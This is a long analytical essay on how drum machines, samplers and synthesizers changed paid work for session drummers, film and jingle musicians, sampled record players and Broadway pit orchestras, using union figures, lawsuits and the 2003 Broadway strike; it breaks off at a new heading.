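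Bralower was younger and less established when somebody brought a TR-808 into one of his sessions. It could play rhythms that he could not, and he found it very threatening. He told Amendola that he was a good drummer but knew he wasn't as good as Steve Gadd, the most admired studio drummer in New York. He also noticed that the stars who recorded at the Power Station all had Linn machines sitting in boxes. Everyone wanted the machines on their records but nobody knew how to use them, so he learned. He programmed drums on Peter Gabriel's *So* and Steve Winwood's *Back in the High Life*, and in 2000 he became a vice president at Atlantic Records.

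Other drummers resented Jimmy Bralower. He says some wept in the control room and others wanted to throw the drum machine through the window. Modern Drummer's *Jimmy Bralower* (1985) began by saying that some people thought of him as the enemy. Some producers asked him to leave his name off the credits because they worried that using a machine would compromise their integrity.

The session drummer Rick Marotta, who had played for Steely Dan and Aretha Franklin, once had more offers than he could accept. By 2003 he could not have made a living from sessions alone. He was composing the music for the television comedy *Everybody Loves Raymond*, which was steady work that he enjoyed somewhat less. A census would still have counted him as a musician or composer. He made this music by himself with a roomful of computers, and that kind of production had reduced the demand for session players.

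Jim Keltner, who had recorded with Bob Dylan and John Lennon, remained in great demand, though he said there had been "an erosion" around him. Bralower's distinction between two kinds of session player explains Keltner's survival well. Producers hire "seat fillers" because a record needs a drummer, but they ask for other players by name. A machine could replace a seat filler but not a player like Keltner. He had no objection to playing alongside drum machines, and did so on Eric Clapton's "No Alibis", with Bralower programming.

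The newspaper sought out these four drummers because they were famous, so they are an unusual sample. Drummers who did worse appear only in their stories. Marotta mentions a well-known colleague from the 1970s who was working at a car dealership. Keltner remembers one who decided to leave Los Angeles and go back to Tulsa because drum machines were taking the work. Keltner advised him to buy a machine instead. An ordinary session drummer's chances were probably closer to that man's than to Keltner's.

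### Who got the programming work

Drum programming was a new task, and at first drummers had an advantage in it. In an advertisement he created for Linn, which ran in *Modern Drummer*, Wrobbel told drummers that producers wanted the LinnDrum on their sessions and that a drummer was naturally the best person to program it (*Going On the offensive inoffensively*). Many drummers seem to have agreed. The drummer on *Human Racing* programmed almost as much as he played for much of the 1980s. Jimmy Hunter told Doles in *Drum Progammers* that a later Linn machine had driven him out of session drumming, and he became a freelance programmer on the same machine.

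When a producer replaced one drummer with one programmer, the number of paid places stayed the same, whereas one keyboard player could replace a whole string section. But many producers hired nobody. Smith stresses that the machines opened drum programming to people who had never played the drums, and he devotes a chapter to Prince, who developed a distinctive way of using the LM-1. Bralower's skill was scarce while the machines were new and confusing. By 2003, the producer Rick Rubin told the Los Angeles Times, anyone with a good idea for a beat could program it and hear it at its best. Drums still had to be programmed, but songwriters and producers increasingly did it themselves.

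### Cost and taste

Rubin also thought audiences had changed. Hip-hop had given them a taste for "relentless, inhumanly perfect" beats, as the newspaper put it, and an album by someone like Britney Spears had no drummer because people wanted the sound of the machine. Brett Garsed replied in his letter that musicians who chose a machine over a drummer usually did so to save money.

Each explanation fits some records, and they have different consequences for work. If a producer uses a machine only because it is cheaper, a drummer can win the job back by charging less or recording faster. But a drummer with an ordinary kit can't give a producer the boom of an 808, even for free. The machines probably also shaped taste by making some beats easier to produce. Linn told Dalla Riva that nearly all the preset beats on his early machines were in 4/4, the most common meter in pop, and that lots of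 people simply used them.

*The evolution of popular music* (Mauch, MacCallum and colleagues, 2015) provides some evidence of what listeners bought. The researchers analyzed 30-second clips of about 17,000 songs from the American singles chart between 1960 and 2010 and sorted their sounds into types. One type, which expert listeners labeled drums, aggressive and percussive, became steadily more common until 1990 and then declined. The researchers concluded that "the reign of the drum machine was over".

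That conclusion goes too far. The same category includes the huge drum sound that Phil Collins made famous on a real kit, so its rise and fall don't reflect the use of machines alone. The largest change they found came around 1991, when rap began to spread through the chart, and rap producers relied heavily on drum machines and samplers. Rubin used an old TR-808 on a record with Jay-Z in 2003. Listeners may have tired of the crashing drums of 1985, but few session drummers returned to the studio as a result.

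### The union's figures in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Times also reports that Local 47 of the American Federation of Musicians once had 16,000 members but fewer than 9,000 by 2003. About five years earlier, the newspaper says, more than 30,000 of the Local's musicians "were contracted for sound recordings" in a year, compared with 23,500 in 2002. Since 30,000 is far more than the membership, these figures must count hirings, with one player appearing many times.

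Hirings had therefore fallen by more than a fifth, but drum machines can account for only a small part of that. The count covers every instrument, and drummers are a small minority of players on a film score or orchestral session. Even if every drummer in Los Angeles had lost all recording work in those five years, most of the fall would remain unexplained. The LM-1 was also almost twenty years old by then, so the fall came too late to be the drum machine's first effect on hiring.

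The report gives several other causes. Bands that played on their own records had been reducing the need for session musicians since the Beatles. Film and television producers were taking recording work abroad, where it cost less. Album sales were falling, and labels were cutting back. Laptops and home studios had become good enough for professional albums. This last change began much earlier, when manufacturers standardized recording equipment. In the Los Angeles Times' *Record Studios Face the Music* (1988), a studio owner complained that anyone with money could buy a studio off the shelf and undercut everybody else.

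Hal Espinosa, a trumpeter and the president of Local 47, remembered running between 11 or 12 television variety shows in the 1960s, work that had since vanished. He blamed new technology and imagined that drummers had suffered most. Testing that would require yearly counts of drum bookings from about 1975, and of bass or guitar bookings on the same kinds of record. If drummers lost much more work than bassists after 1980, drum machines would be the most likely reason. The Local's totals can't be used for this comparison because they begin late and combine every instrument. A drop in record releases around 1980 also makes the test harder, because it would have reduced drummers' work in the same years that the first Linn machines arrived.

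### "We didn't disappear"

The drummer on *Human Racing* recalls predictions that drums were dead and says "we didn't disappear!" He found plenty of session work later in the 1980s, as producers grew bored with synthesized pop and began adding real drums to it. Smith agrees that the machines did not make drummers obsolete. Longreads' *Give the Drummer Some* (2023), which introduces Stilgoe's essay, goes further and calls drummers irreplaceable because they are human.

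Drum machines did not eliminate drumming as an occupation. Rock bands kept their drummers, and the Los Angeles Times reported that one younger session player, Josh Freese, combined studio work with membership in three bands. But session drumming was a different job from playing in a band, and someone who made a living from it in 1975 could not simply join an established group. Even Jim Keltner, who was still working steadily, described a decline in session work, and his account carries some weight because he had no failure of his own to explain.

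Dalla Riva accepts that the machines put some musicians out of work but argues that they helped the music industry grow, noting that it was much bigger in the 1980s than in the 1940s. This argument relies on the productivity effect, but the dates do not support it well, because most of those forty years had passed before anyone could buy an LM-1. Cheaper production may well have led to more records later, but that does not help drummers if the additional records have programmed drums.

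In live music, the union could still make trouble for someone who replaced a band. Don Lewis had built an instrument from an organ and several synthesizers so he could play as a full band by himself. In 1984 Local 6 of the American Federation of Musicians picketed the convention center in Oakland, California, before he was due to play there. Lewis complained that the union was illegally trying to force him to rejoin it, and a judge dismissed the case in 1985. He put the instrument in storage and found other ways to support his family. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1992, too late to save his act. The union could hardly use pickets to stop people from programming a LinnDrum at home.

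The work also changed for session drummers who kept their jobs. Modern Drummer's *In The Loop With The Pros* lists the old requirements as good time, good-sounding drums, the ability to read music and a pleasant personality. From the 1980s, more and more drummers also triggered electronic sounds from their kits, and in the 1990s they had to cope with loops and computers. The internet later gave them customers who could never have afforded Hal Blaine. By 2015 a songwriter could send a track to a drummer anywhere in the world and get a part back, at advertised prices starting at £50 or $75, according to Sound On Sound. Economists expect falling costs to create new demand like this, but the prices were low, and the same songwriter could instead buy software containing detailed recordings of a drum kit.

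## Sampled instruments and sampled records

A sampled instrument is a set of recorded single notes or hits from a real instrument, which the buyer plays from a keyboard or computer. The drum software that a songwriter can now buy instead of hiring a drummer is one example. Hip-hop producers used samplers differently, building new tracks around a few seconds of an old record. Players lost bookings in jingles, television and film to sampled instruments. They lost fewer to record sampling, but musicians whose old performances were reused in new hits rarely received any of the money.

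### How recorded notes replace a player

In a sampled instrument, a computer triggers recordings of individual notes played on a real instrument, as Scientific American's *Why Digital Music Looks Set to Replace Live Performances* explains. A sampled violin therefore has the sound of a real violin, which no synthesizer of the 1970s could offer, but it is hard to recreate a whole instrument from a few recorded notes.

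The simplest way to make a sampled instrument is to record one note and play it back at different speeds. Raising a note by one semitone means playing it about 1.06 times as fast (the twelfth root of two), so raising it by seven semitones means about 1.5 times as fast. A three-second violin note then lasts two seconds, and the player's vibrato speeds up by half. Beyond a few semitones the result sounds wrong, so makers of sampled instruments record many separate notes. If a violin has a range of 45 semitones, recording every third one gives 15 notes. With four levels of loudness, five styles of bowing, and three takes of each so that repeated notes don't sound identical, the violin needs 900 recordings.

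The first samplers had far too little memory for that. The Fairlight held about a second of sound per voice. It cost around $25,000 when it went on sale in 1979, according to MusicRadar's *The 4 iconic samplers that changed musical history*. The American company E-mu released the Emulator in 1981, and MusicRadar's *Blast from the past* credits it with starting the business of selling ready-made samples. Lavengood (2022), in *The Yamaha DX7 in Synthesizer History*, writes that stars who could afford such instruments, including Kate Bush and Duran Duran, used them to give their music a new sound. Because these musicians wanted new sounds rather than cheaper violins, the early samplers probably displaced few players on pop records.

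Advertising was more exposed. *The History and Semiotics of Early Electronic Advertising Music* (Temple, 2017) shows that agencies had used electronic music since the late 1950s, but much of it consisted of strange little sounds that no band would have supplied, such as a logo for American Express lasting a few seconds. Samplers could reproduce the sound of a band, and in July 1986 *Synthesizer society* (Franckling, 1986) reported that agencies and studios no longer had to hire full bands or orchestras to record jingles or soundtracks, though it gave no count of the sessions lost.

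Losing a jingle hurt musicians more than losing most other sessions. A New York musician who worked on jingles in the early 1980s recalls in Local 802's *In My Solitude* that a commercial might run for 13 weeks to several years and pay residuals (further fees for continued use). An agency that used samples could avoid owing residuals to a whole band.

By the early 2000s an ordinary computer could store samples of a full orchestra, and companies such as the Vienna Symphonic Library were selling them. Film and television composers now commonly write with these samples and use them to play the director a complete draft of the score. Players get the most work if an orchestra then records the whole score again, less if a few players record over the samples, and none if the draft goes into the film as it is. Using samples instead of players saves the largest films a trivial share of their budgets.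 A $100 million production might spend less than $400,000, or 0.4 percent of its budget, on musicians' pay, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How the rise of streaming could turn Hollywood musicians into an endangered species*. Samples matter far more to a composer scoring an episode with a small budget and a tight deadline.

### Jan Hammer and *Miami Vice*

Jan Hammer, a Czech-born keyboard player known for his work with the jazz-rock group the Mahavishnu Orchestra, scored the American police series *Miami Vice* in a farmhouse in upstate New York. For several years he had an episode due almost every week of the season. He told Ed Jones (1988), in *Miami Nice Guy*, that he first saw each episode on a Tuesday and had to send the finished tape to Los Angeles by Sunday. One episode might need 15 minutes of music and the next 35. A season had at least 22 episodes, and he played and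 recorded everything himself.

Hammer used the Fairlight for drums, bass and orchestration. He couldn't afford one at first, and eventually paid for it with money from film soundtracks. He told Scott (1986), in *Hammer Strikes Out!*, that he sampled percussion from his old master tapes, and that the snare drum on the show's theme was an old Ludwig. He used piano samples for a piece called "Theresa" because he had no time to set up microphones around a real piano or make sure his children did not scream during the take. Sampled guitar never felt right to him, so he played a few simple guitar parts and imitated the rest on synthesizers.

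A studio band could have earned a good deal from this show. Franckling counted 44 episodes in the first two seasons. If the producers had booked 20 players for one session per episode, that would have meant 880 paid bookings for individual musicians.

But the sampler caused only some of that loss. Hammer said in 1986 that he had been working this way for seven years, but he first saw a Fairlight in 1981 or 1982. Multitrack tape and synthesizers had already made a one-man band possible, and the Fairlight made it fast enough for weekly television. The producers also wanted Hammer in particular. Michael Mann used some of Hammer's existing tapes almost unchanged in the pilot. When Hammer quit after the third season, the producers auditioned other composers, were not thrilled with them and talked him into coming back.

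Hammer returned on condition that he could share the work with John Peterson, who wrote in his style, so the workload created a job for a second composer. Hammer had also begun to automate the composing. A program on his Commodore 64, a cheap home computer, generated phrases from scales and probabilities he set, and he layered and repeated them. By January 1988 he had written most of the music for two or three episodes this way.

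Wally Heider, a retired studio owner, told the Los Angeles Times in 1988 that five people with keyboards and maybe one live drummer had replaced the 60-piece film orchestra. He was exaggerating, since John Williams and others kept recording with full orchestras throughout the decade. Measuring how much work disappeared requires counts of players or wages, and people often cite two sets of figures.

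### Forty percent fewer players in New York

Pawlo links a 40 percent fall in players on New York recording contracts to sampled sounds. He was recalling, forty years later, a Local 802 survey for 1983 to 1984, and he joined the Local only in 1985. He doesn't give the number of contracts or make clear which year the 40 percent is measured against.

The choice of year makes a big difference because the record business was in a slump. The Los Angeles Times' *Recording Studios* gives figures from the industry's trade association for new albums from the major companies: 4,170 in 1978, 3,000 in 1980 and 2,170 in 1984. The number fell by 28 percent in the four years from 1980, and by nearly 50 percent in the six years from 1978. The newspaper mistakenly reports the fall of nearly 50 percent as having taken four years.

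If the number of players per album had stayed the same, hirings would have fallen at the same rate as albums. Any further fall in hirings would mean fewer players per album, which is the effect machines would have. The table shows this calculation for three possible starting years. The newspaper's report of the association's figures omits 1983, so the first row assumes that releases fell at a steady rate after 1980, about 8 percent a year.

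| Year the 40 percent is measured from | Fall in album releases by 1984 | Implied change in players per album |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | about 8 percent | 35 percent fewer |
| 1980 | 28 percent | 17 percent fewer |
| 1978 | 48 percent | 15 percent more |

The same survey could therefore mean that each record used a third fewer players within a year, or that the slump accounts for the whole drop. Pawlo's wording best fits a comparison of 1983 with 1984. Few studios owned a sampler by then, so if machines caused a sudden drop, they were more likely synthesizers and drum machines. MIDI and Yamaha's DX7, a digital synthesizer that ordinary professionals could afford, both arrived in 1983.

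Albums were only part of the work. New York also had a large jingle business, which the union had just undercut. *For the Record* (Burlingame 1997), a history of recording musicians' politics, describes a deal that the American Federation of Musicians signed in July 1982 with Tuesday Productions, a non-union jingle company in San Diego. The deal allowed Tuesday to pay players $40 an hour instead of $64.40, with no residuals. Tuesday's tracks aired on stations across the United States. Dennis Dreith, a Los Angeles arranger who wrote for a competing firm, told Burlingame that the deal cost his side of the business huge amounts of money overnight. Advertisers who switched to Tuesday would have reduced the number of New York contracts even if live players had performed every note.

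A count of union contracts also misses sessions that nobody reports to the union. By 2000 these "dark dates" had become common enough for Local 802 to start a campaign against them (*Union Launches Campaign in Recording Field*, 2000). In the survey, an unreported session would look the same as one replaced by a sampler. Because there are so many possible causes, Pawlo's figure is decent evidence that New York players lost recording work in the early 1980s, but poor evidence that samplers took it.

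### Film wages in Los Angeles

The other figure covers a longer period and comes from a report by the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy (LAANE), a campaigning research group. Los Angeles musicians' earnings from recording sessions fell from $50 million in 1998 to $15.5 million in 2013, a drop that press reports usually give as 68 percent. The Los Angeles Times article *Who gets left out of all those Hollywood tax incentives?* (2014) summarizes the report as saying that synthesizers let composers imitate a live ensemble, if imperfectly, and that producers began using pop songs instead of commissioning scores. Producers also hired cheaper musicians abroad. Musicians in Macedonia recorded the score of *Draft Day* while its composer stayed in Los Angeles, and the film received a $4.9 million tax credit for shooting in Ohio.

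The Los Angeles wage total doesn't distinguish between work eliminated by samples and work moved to musicians elsewhere, as when a score is recorded in Macedonia. Most of the missing work went to London and Eastern Europe, according to JazzLine's *Los Angeles Musicians Earnings Fall*, and the summary in EARN's *Keeping the Score* names only offshoring as the cause. But JazzLine also notes that the report was funded by the American Federation of Musicians, whose Local 47 was lobbying California over film tax credits that year. The union had good reason to emphasize the jobs that went abroad, because a legislature can require a subsidized film to record its score in the state but can hardly forbid composers to use samples.

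Timing doesn't separate the two causes either. Local 47's members earned $30 million from film and television in 2007, according to ArtsJournal's *Offshoring Hollywood Musicians* (2014). If that figure is comparable with LAANE's, wages fell 5 to 6 percent a year up to 2007 and about 10 percent a year afterwards. Sampled orchestras improved greatly over those years, but directing a recording session from another continent also became easier.

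Producers were sending recording work abroad long before the sampler. In the early 1950s the musicians' union demanded 5 percent of a television show's budget for a trust fund before its members would record the score. Most producers refused and bought music recorded in England, Germany or Mexico, which they could reuse without further payment. By 1955, Burlingame writes, four-fifths of filmed television shows had scores of this kind.

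New York lost film work even faster than Los Angeles. Bubacz and Manchester (2008), in *A View from Behind the Glass*, report that musicians' wages from film and television recording there fell by nearly 72 percent from one 18-month period to the next, which ended in June 2008. Samples cannot have improved enough in that time to explain the fall. Bubacz, who managed a large recording studio, and Manchester, an engineer, blamed the union's insistence on residuals, which independent producers would not accept. Even in the peak year of 2006, the city's union musicians earned nearly $2.7 million from theatrical films, according to Local 802's *Meeting of the Minds*, so a handful of films could change the total a great deal. Still, the case shows that a city's recording work can collapse without any new machine.

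Some people made the same complaint about Los Angeles. Richard Kraft, an agent for film composers, argued in Capital & Main's *California Expose* that residuals made the city uncompetitive with London, where players belong to a union but receive none. To test this, Local 47 booked a 75-piece orchestra in November 2014 to record the score of *The Age of Adaline* for 25 percent more up front in place of residuals. Hypebot's *LA Studio Musicians Income Fell 68%* (2015) reports that the federation's president cancelled the session when he learned that Lionsgate, which had no agreement with the union, would distribute the film. The session would have given some idea of how much work these terms could bring back, and so how much had been lost for other reasons.

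Samples and offshoring are also connected through the package deal, in which a composer receives a single fee for a finished score and pays for musicians and recording out of it. LAANE estimated that these deals covered more than 65 percent of film scoring and 95 percent of television work. The composer keeps whatever is left of the fee, and can keep more by using a sample library or hiring an orchestra in Prague. Many scores probably combine the two. Samples must account for some of the fall in wages, and for more of it in television than in big films, but estimating their share would require knowing how many hours foreign orchestras spent on American scores.

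Session wages also leave out much of what established players earn. Residuals can be twice the original pay, and film companies paid $83 million into the residuals fund in one fiscal year, according to Local 802's *Keeping the Big Picture in Mind*. A violinist who had worked on successful films in the 1990s could therefore live on residuals for years as new sessions became scarce, but younger players didn't have that income.

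### Tracks built from old records

Sampled instruments and sampled records were never entirely separate. One of the Fairlight's most famous sounds, Orch 5, was an orchestral chord from a record of Stravinsky's *The Firebird*. Hammer used it sparingly because by itself it had become "a dead giveaway". Miles Davis disliked the trumpet sounds on synthesizers, so he loaded samples of his own trumpet into an Emulator. Franckling reports that Davis also planned to sample the Count Basie orchestra's brass section for his next album.

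Hip-hop producers sampled longer passages. In the 1970s DJs had used two copies of a record on two turntables to repeat the break, the part where everyone but the drummer stops playing. The Conversation's *The story of the funky drummer* credits affordable samplers such as the E-mu SP-1200 with bringing this method into the studio. A producer sampled the break, trimmed it so the end ran smoothly into the beginning, and set it to repeat under a new vocal. Others cut the break into single drum hits and programmed them into a new rhythm. The SP-1200 held only about ten seconds of sound, so producers played a 33 rpm record at 45 rpm while sampling it, then slowed the sample down. This saved about a quarter of the memory and gave the drums a grainy sound that many came to prefer.

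Record sampling replaced some players. Before samplers were affordable, rap labels hired musicians to replay the grooves DJs were using. On "Rapper's Delight" (1979), a band plays the groove of Chic's "Good Times", and the label, Sugar Hill, kept a house band for its later records. Drum machines and samplers then replaced these musicians. But many later producers worked at home with very little money and would never have hired a funk band. The players on the sampled records didn't lose work to sampling either, since nobody in 1988 could have hired James Brown's band of 1969. Their stake was in whether they would get a share of the money their old recordings were now earning.

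### Two lawsuits and a licensing market

A record carries two copyrights, one in the song, which a publisher usually controls, and one in the recording, which a record company usually controls. A producer who wants to sample the record legally needs permission from both, but in the 1980s many producers sampled without asking.

*Grand Upright v. Warner* (1991) changed that. The rapper Biz Markie had looped part of Gilbert O'Sullivan's "Alone Again (Naturally)", and his side had asked for permission but released the track without it. The federal judge in New York, Kevin Duffy, began his ruling with the commandment "Thou shalt not steal". He ordered a halt to sales of the record and referred the matter to prosecutors, who brought no charges. He did not consider whether a shorter or more heavily altered sample might be lawful. Markie called his next album *All Samples Cleared!*

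*Bridgeport v. Dimension* (2005) concerned a much smaller sample. The group N.W.A had taken two seconds of guitar from a Funkadelic record, lowered the pitch and looped it in a track that was later used in a film. The trial court ruled that the sample was too slight to count as copying. The appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan disagreed, holding that any sample of a recording needed permission, however short: "Get a license or do not sample." In 2016 the appeals court that covers California rejected that rule in a case about a split-second horn chord in Madonna's "Vogue". The law on very short samples still depends on where the case is heard.

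Record companies were routinely licensing samples long before 2005. The owners typically asked for a fee in advance, a share of the new song's income, or both, so a track made from a dozen records became very expensive. By making sampling more expensive, copyright law brought session players a little work. American copyright in a recording protects the recorded sounds but not an imitation of them, so a producer who hires musicians to re-create a passage needs permission only from the owner of the song. Dr. Dre often did this in the 1990s.

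### What the players received

The drummer Clyde Stubblefield gained nothing from sampling. His solo of about 20 seconds on James Brown's "Funky Drummer", recorded in 1969, has since appeared on well over 1,000 recordings, according to The Conversation's *Funky Drummer*. Brown usually paid his musicians only for the session and credited himself as the only author. Yet Stubblefield told Sisario (2011), in *The face behind a drummer's beat*, that the band played what it wanted to on a song and nobody directed him. Early rappers rarely paid for the sample, and when they did, Sisario writes, any royalties went to Brown.

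Licensing couldn't fix this, because the fees go to owners. Suppose a producer buys the right to use the solo for $10,000, half for the song and half for the recording. Stricter courts make the producer more likely to pay, but Stubblefield gets nothing either way. A record company that now licenses its catalog for training AI models is in much the same position as Brown, and the session players on those records, like Stubblefield, get nothing unless their contracts give them a share.

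Copyright owners were not always paid either. Thousands of hip-hop and jungle tracks use the "Amen break", seven seconds of drumming by Gregory Coleman on a 1969 record by the Winstons. The group's leader, Richard Spencer, held the copyright but learned about the sampling only in the 1990s, and he never collected royalties. In 2015, nine years after Coleman died, fans raised about £24,000 for Spencer online.

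A union contract can entitle session players to payment even when copyright does not. The American Federation of Musicians has long required companies to pay players again for certain new uses of a recording, such as when a film includes an existing record. This depends on knowing who played. AFM's *SRLA Musician Packet* (2026) tells musicians to report each session on a form that lists everyone who worked on it and the details needed to pay them. These forms also help establish whom a company owes later. They don't help players on a dark date, a session held outside a union contract, and the union cannot collect from a producer who samples a record in secret.

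Players who record a sample library are better placed, because they know what they are making and can bargain before they play. Publishers usually pay them a session fee and keep the income from sales, though a few, including Spitfire Audio in London, have also paid royalties, which can add a lot to what players earn. A hypothetical library that takes 60 players ten sessions to record, at $300 each per session, would cost $180,000 in fees, or $3,000 a player. If 10,000 composers then bought it for $500 each, it would bring in $5 million. A 5 percent royalty split among the players would add about $4,200 each, more than doubling their earnings.

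The same imaginary library also shows how hard it is to judge substitution from sales. Recording it created 600 paid places. If only ten of the 10,000 buyers would otherwise have hired the same orchestra for one session each, the library eliminated as many places as it created, even if the other 9,990 were students and hobbyists who could never have paid an orchestra. So the extra money that orchestras earn from recording samples is weak evidence that players as a group benefit, though Adam Douglas offers it as a reason not to worry. The players who lose bookings may also live in a different city from those who record the samples.

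Even when musicians are promised royalties, they may not be paid. Late in life, Stubblefield recorded a set of beats for others to sample, to accompany a documentary about music copyright. Anyone could use them in return for credit and 15 percent of commercial sales. By his own count, he had already made four or five albums of ready-made beats, and he had not been paid for all of them. "They sent us royalty papers, but no checks," he said of one he recorded for a Japanese company.

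## Synthesizers in Broadway and other theatre orchestras

Session musicians could rarely stop a producer from using samples in a home studio. Players in Broadway's orchestra pits had more protection because their contract sets theatre minimums, the smallest number of musicians each theatre must employ for a musical. Broadway producers can buy the same machines as producers elsewhere, and they often stage the same show in other cities that have no such rule. This makes theatre the clearest test of whether a union contract can slow the replacement of players.

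### How the minimums work

The earliest surviving Broadway contract, from 1963, required at least 25 musicians in any theatre with more than 1,100 seats, according to *The History of Broadway Theatre Minimums* (2002) in Local 802's magazine, Allegro. By 1972 the contract set a minimum for each theatre, and eleven of the largest had a minimum of 26. Producers wanted smaller orchestras, and in 1975 the musicians went on strike for 25 days, closing all nine musicals then running. The settlement lowered the minimum by one or two players in several large theatres. It also required producers to get the union's permission to use a synthesizer, and the union would give it only if no musician lost work or earnings.

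In 1987 the union gave up that veto. Producers could now use synthesizers, recorded music and any device invented later, as long as they hired the minimum number of players. In return, the producers agreed not to bargain over the minimums until September 1993. Broadway's musicians had a written staffing rule similar to the one John Morton had wanted in Britain.

Touring musicals mostly had no such rule. Under a touring agreement that AFM Local 802 describes, a Local that already had a minimum in 1992 could keep a minimum of up to 16 local players, though generally not for visits of a week or less. Local 802's lawyer, Leonard Leibowitz, wrote in its *Broadway Epilogue* (2003) that it was by then the only Local with any minimums left in its theatre contract.

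### What one synthesizer player saves

Broadway musicians who reproduce several instruments on a synthesizer receive a 25 percent premium. The Christian Science Monitor's *Broadway Tests Synthesizer; Replacement for Orchestra?* (1990) describes one of them, Pam Drews, who played the harp, grand piano, marimba, celesta and xylophone parts on a synthesizer for *Jerome Robbins' Broadway*. The newspaper reported that a synthesizer could replace four or five musicians.

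In early 2003 the basic wage was $1,350 a week, so a synthesizer player cost $1,687.50 with the premium. The table shows what a producer could save at those rates.

| Players replaced by one | Their weekly pay | Weekly saving | Share of their pay saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $5,400 | $3,712.50 | 69 percent |
| 5 | $6,750 | $5,062.50 | 75 percent |
| 8 | $10,800 | $9,112.50 | 84 percent |

Over a full year, replacing four players would save about $193,000 in wages, and replacing five would save about $263,000. Producers say each musician costs $88,000 a year including benefits. At that figure, the savings would be roughly $246,000 for four players and $334,000 for five.

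However, a producer can save this money only on players above the minimum. Suppose a show employs 18 musicians in a theatre with a minimum of 18. If one synthesizer player replaces five violinists, only 14 players remain, and the producer has to hire four more. The producer saves nothing and also has to pay the synthesizer premium of $337.50 a week.

The agreement between The Broadway League and AFM Local 802 (2011) set no minimum number of musicians for concerts and other productions without a script, but it made synthesizers expensive to use. Each synthesizer player in these productions earned a premium of 150 percent if the band had ten or fewer other musicians, falling in steps to 25 percent for a band with 31 or more. At the highest rate, replacing four players with one synthesizer player saved only one and a half basic wages, compared with two and three-quarters in an ordinary musical.

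### *Grand Hotel* and the players above the minimum

In 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *Strike Out the Band?* reported that the producers of *Grand Hotel*, a musical at the Martin Beck Theatre, had replaced eight string players with one synthesizer player, calling it a necessary economy. The producers had originally added the eight to the theatre's minimum orchestra, which the article gives as 18 players and Allegro lists as 16. Union officials objected that the change was unfair and unmusical, but the contract allowed it and the synthesizer player was a union member.

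In 2010, the producers of a Broadway revival of *West Side Story* dismissed five string players, half the section, and replaced them with a synthesizer, according to a violinist's article for AFM Local 802. The revival had been using the show's original orchestrations for 29 players, according to Newsday. The minimum orchestra size at its theatre, the Palace, was 18, so the minimum did not protect those five jobs.

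From 1993, producers could also ask to go below the minimum by applying for "Special Situation" status, for example if a show's composer had written for a small rock band. The producers of *Saturday Night Fever* applied with a score that used three synthesizers to imitate strings, horns and a harp. A panel of musicians told AFM Local 802 that the music needed a larger ensemble, and the union rejected the application. The producers went to arbitration and won the right to count actors or singers playing toy instruments toward the minimum. Few producers would have gone to such trouble unless the minimum was forcing them to hire players they did not want.

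### Keyboards during contract disputes

In 1991 two companies used keyboards to keep performing without a union agreement. One was the Washington Opera, whose contract with the Kennedy Center's orchestra had expired on 31 August. The Los Angeles Times' *An Unusual 'Don Carlo' in Washington* (1991) reports that on 24 October the company's general director, Martin Feinstein, cancelled the orchestra's rehearsals for Verdi's *Don Carlo*. The production opened in November with two pianos and a synthesizer. The synthesizer supplied only the bells and organ, so the two pianists played most of the orchestra's music.

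The Long Beach Civic Light Opera, in California, had also failed to agree on a new contract. It staged *Hello, Dolly!* with 11 musicians, including two keyboard players, and planned to use synthesizers for *The Nutcracker* if the dispute continued.

An orchestra has less bargaining power if management can open the show without it, though neither case shows that a company could do without its orchestra permanently. Broadway musicians were already worried about losing that power. Jack Gale, a board member of Local 802, told The Christian Science Monitor that *Cats* and *Me and My Girl* had tried a few performances with synthesized music. He thought it worked for *Cats*, whose score is modernistic, but not for *Me and My Girl*. Some of his colleagues feared that producers would prepare a synthesizer backup for every musical in case of a strike.

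### The strike of 2003

When the musicians' contract came up for renewal in March 2003, the producers' association, now called the Broadway League, wanted to abolish minimum orchestra sizes. The Los Angeles Times article *Ready to strike up the canned* reported that each theatre with a musical had a computer ready to play the score, and that actors in about 20 shows had rehearsed with the recordings. Musicians later learned that producers had spent up to $100,000 per show on the equipment, according to Elsila's *Broadway Musicians Take a Stand* (2003).

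The League said that the minimums added unwarranted costs to shows and that live music flourished in London's West End without them. The union's president, Bill Moriarity, replied that no producer could resist cutting the orchestra, and pointed to the small bands and synthesizers in touring shows. He said that about 325 musicians were working on Broadway at the time, out of about 1,200 who regularly worked there. Producers had asked 19 times in ten years for smaller bands, and the union had approved most of the requests.

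Both sides cited a union survey in which 90 percent of 600 theatregoers said they would not pay current prices for canned music. The League's president, Jed Bernstein, said it proved that producers had every reason to keep live players. But the theatregoers were asked about canned music, and a producer could cut an orchestra from 24 players to 12 and still advertise live music. The union also had some doubt that audiences would notice the difference. Leibowitz wrote afterwards that one of the union's main aims had been to keep the public from hearing virtual orchestras at all, since many theatregoers were tourists used to mostly mechanical music at home.

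The League opened the talks by proposing no minimum number of players. On the eve of the strike it was offering a minimum of 14 in the big theatres, as Playbill's *Pickets Line Up in Front of Theatres* reports, and its final offer was 15. The union was willing to take one or two players off the existing minimums of 24 to 26.

The musicians walked out on 7 March. Actors and stagehands refused to cross the picket line, so the recordings were useless and all but one musical shut down. The two sides settled four days later, after overnight mediation at the mayor's residence. The minimum number of musicians became 19 in six of the largest theatres and 18 in seven others. The table shows the changes at some of the theatres.

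| Theatre | 1972 | 1975 | 1993 | After 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadway | 26 | 26 | 26 | 19 |
| Majestic | 26 | 26 | 26 | 18 |
| Minskoff | 26 | 24 | 24 | 19 |
| Richard Rodgers | 26 | 25 | 24 | 14 |
| Neil Simon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Al Hirschfeld (formerly Martin Beck) | 20 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Ethel Barrymore | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Elsila calculated that the new contract guaranteed 93 fewer places. The old minimums for all the listed theatres totalled 452, so the cut was about a fifth. Fewer jobs than that were lost immediately, because shows already running kept their old minimums and many small theatres hired more players than they had to. The union won a promise that the minimums would not fall further for ten years.

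Leibowitz defended the settlement by pointing out that Broadway had gained jobs after the cuts of 1975 and 1993. That is weak reassurance, because the number of jobs depends heavily on how many musicals are running. The earlier cuts had also removed only one or two players from most large theatres, while this one removed between five and ten. His stronger evidence was that *Wicked* and *Gypsy* were about to open with 24 players each, well above the new minimum.

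Synthesizers are only one reason for small orchestras. *Oklahoma!* opened in 1943 with 28 players, and many current shows have fewer than half as many, according to Playbill's *Everything Old is New Again*. Even 28 was a compromise for composers who were trained to write for about 50. Many recent musicals also have pop scores that do not need a large string section.

### The Sinfonia

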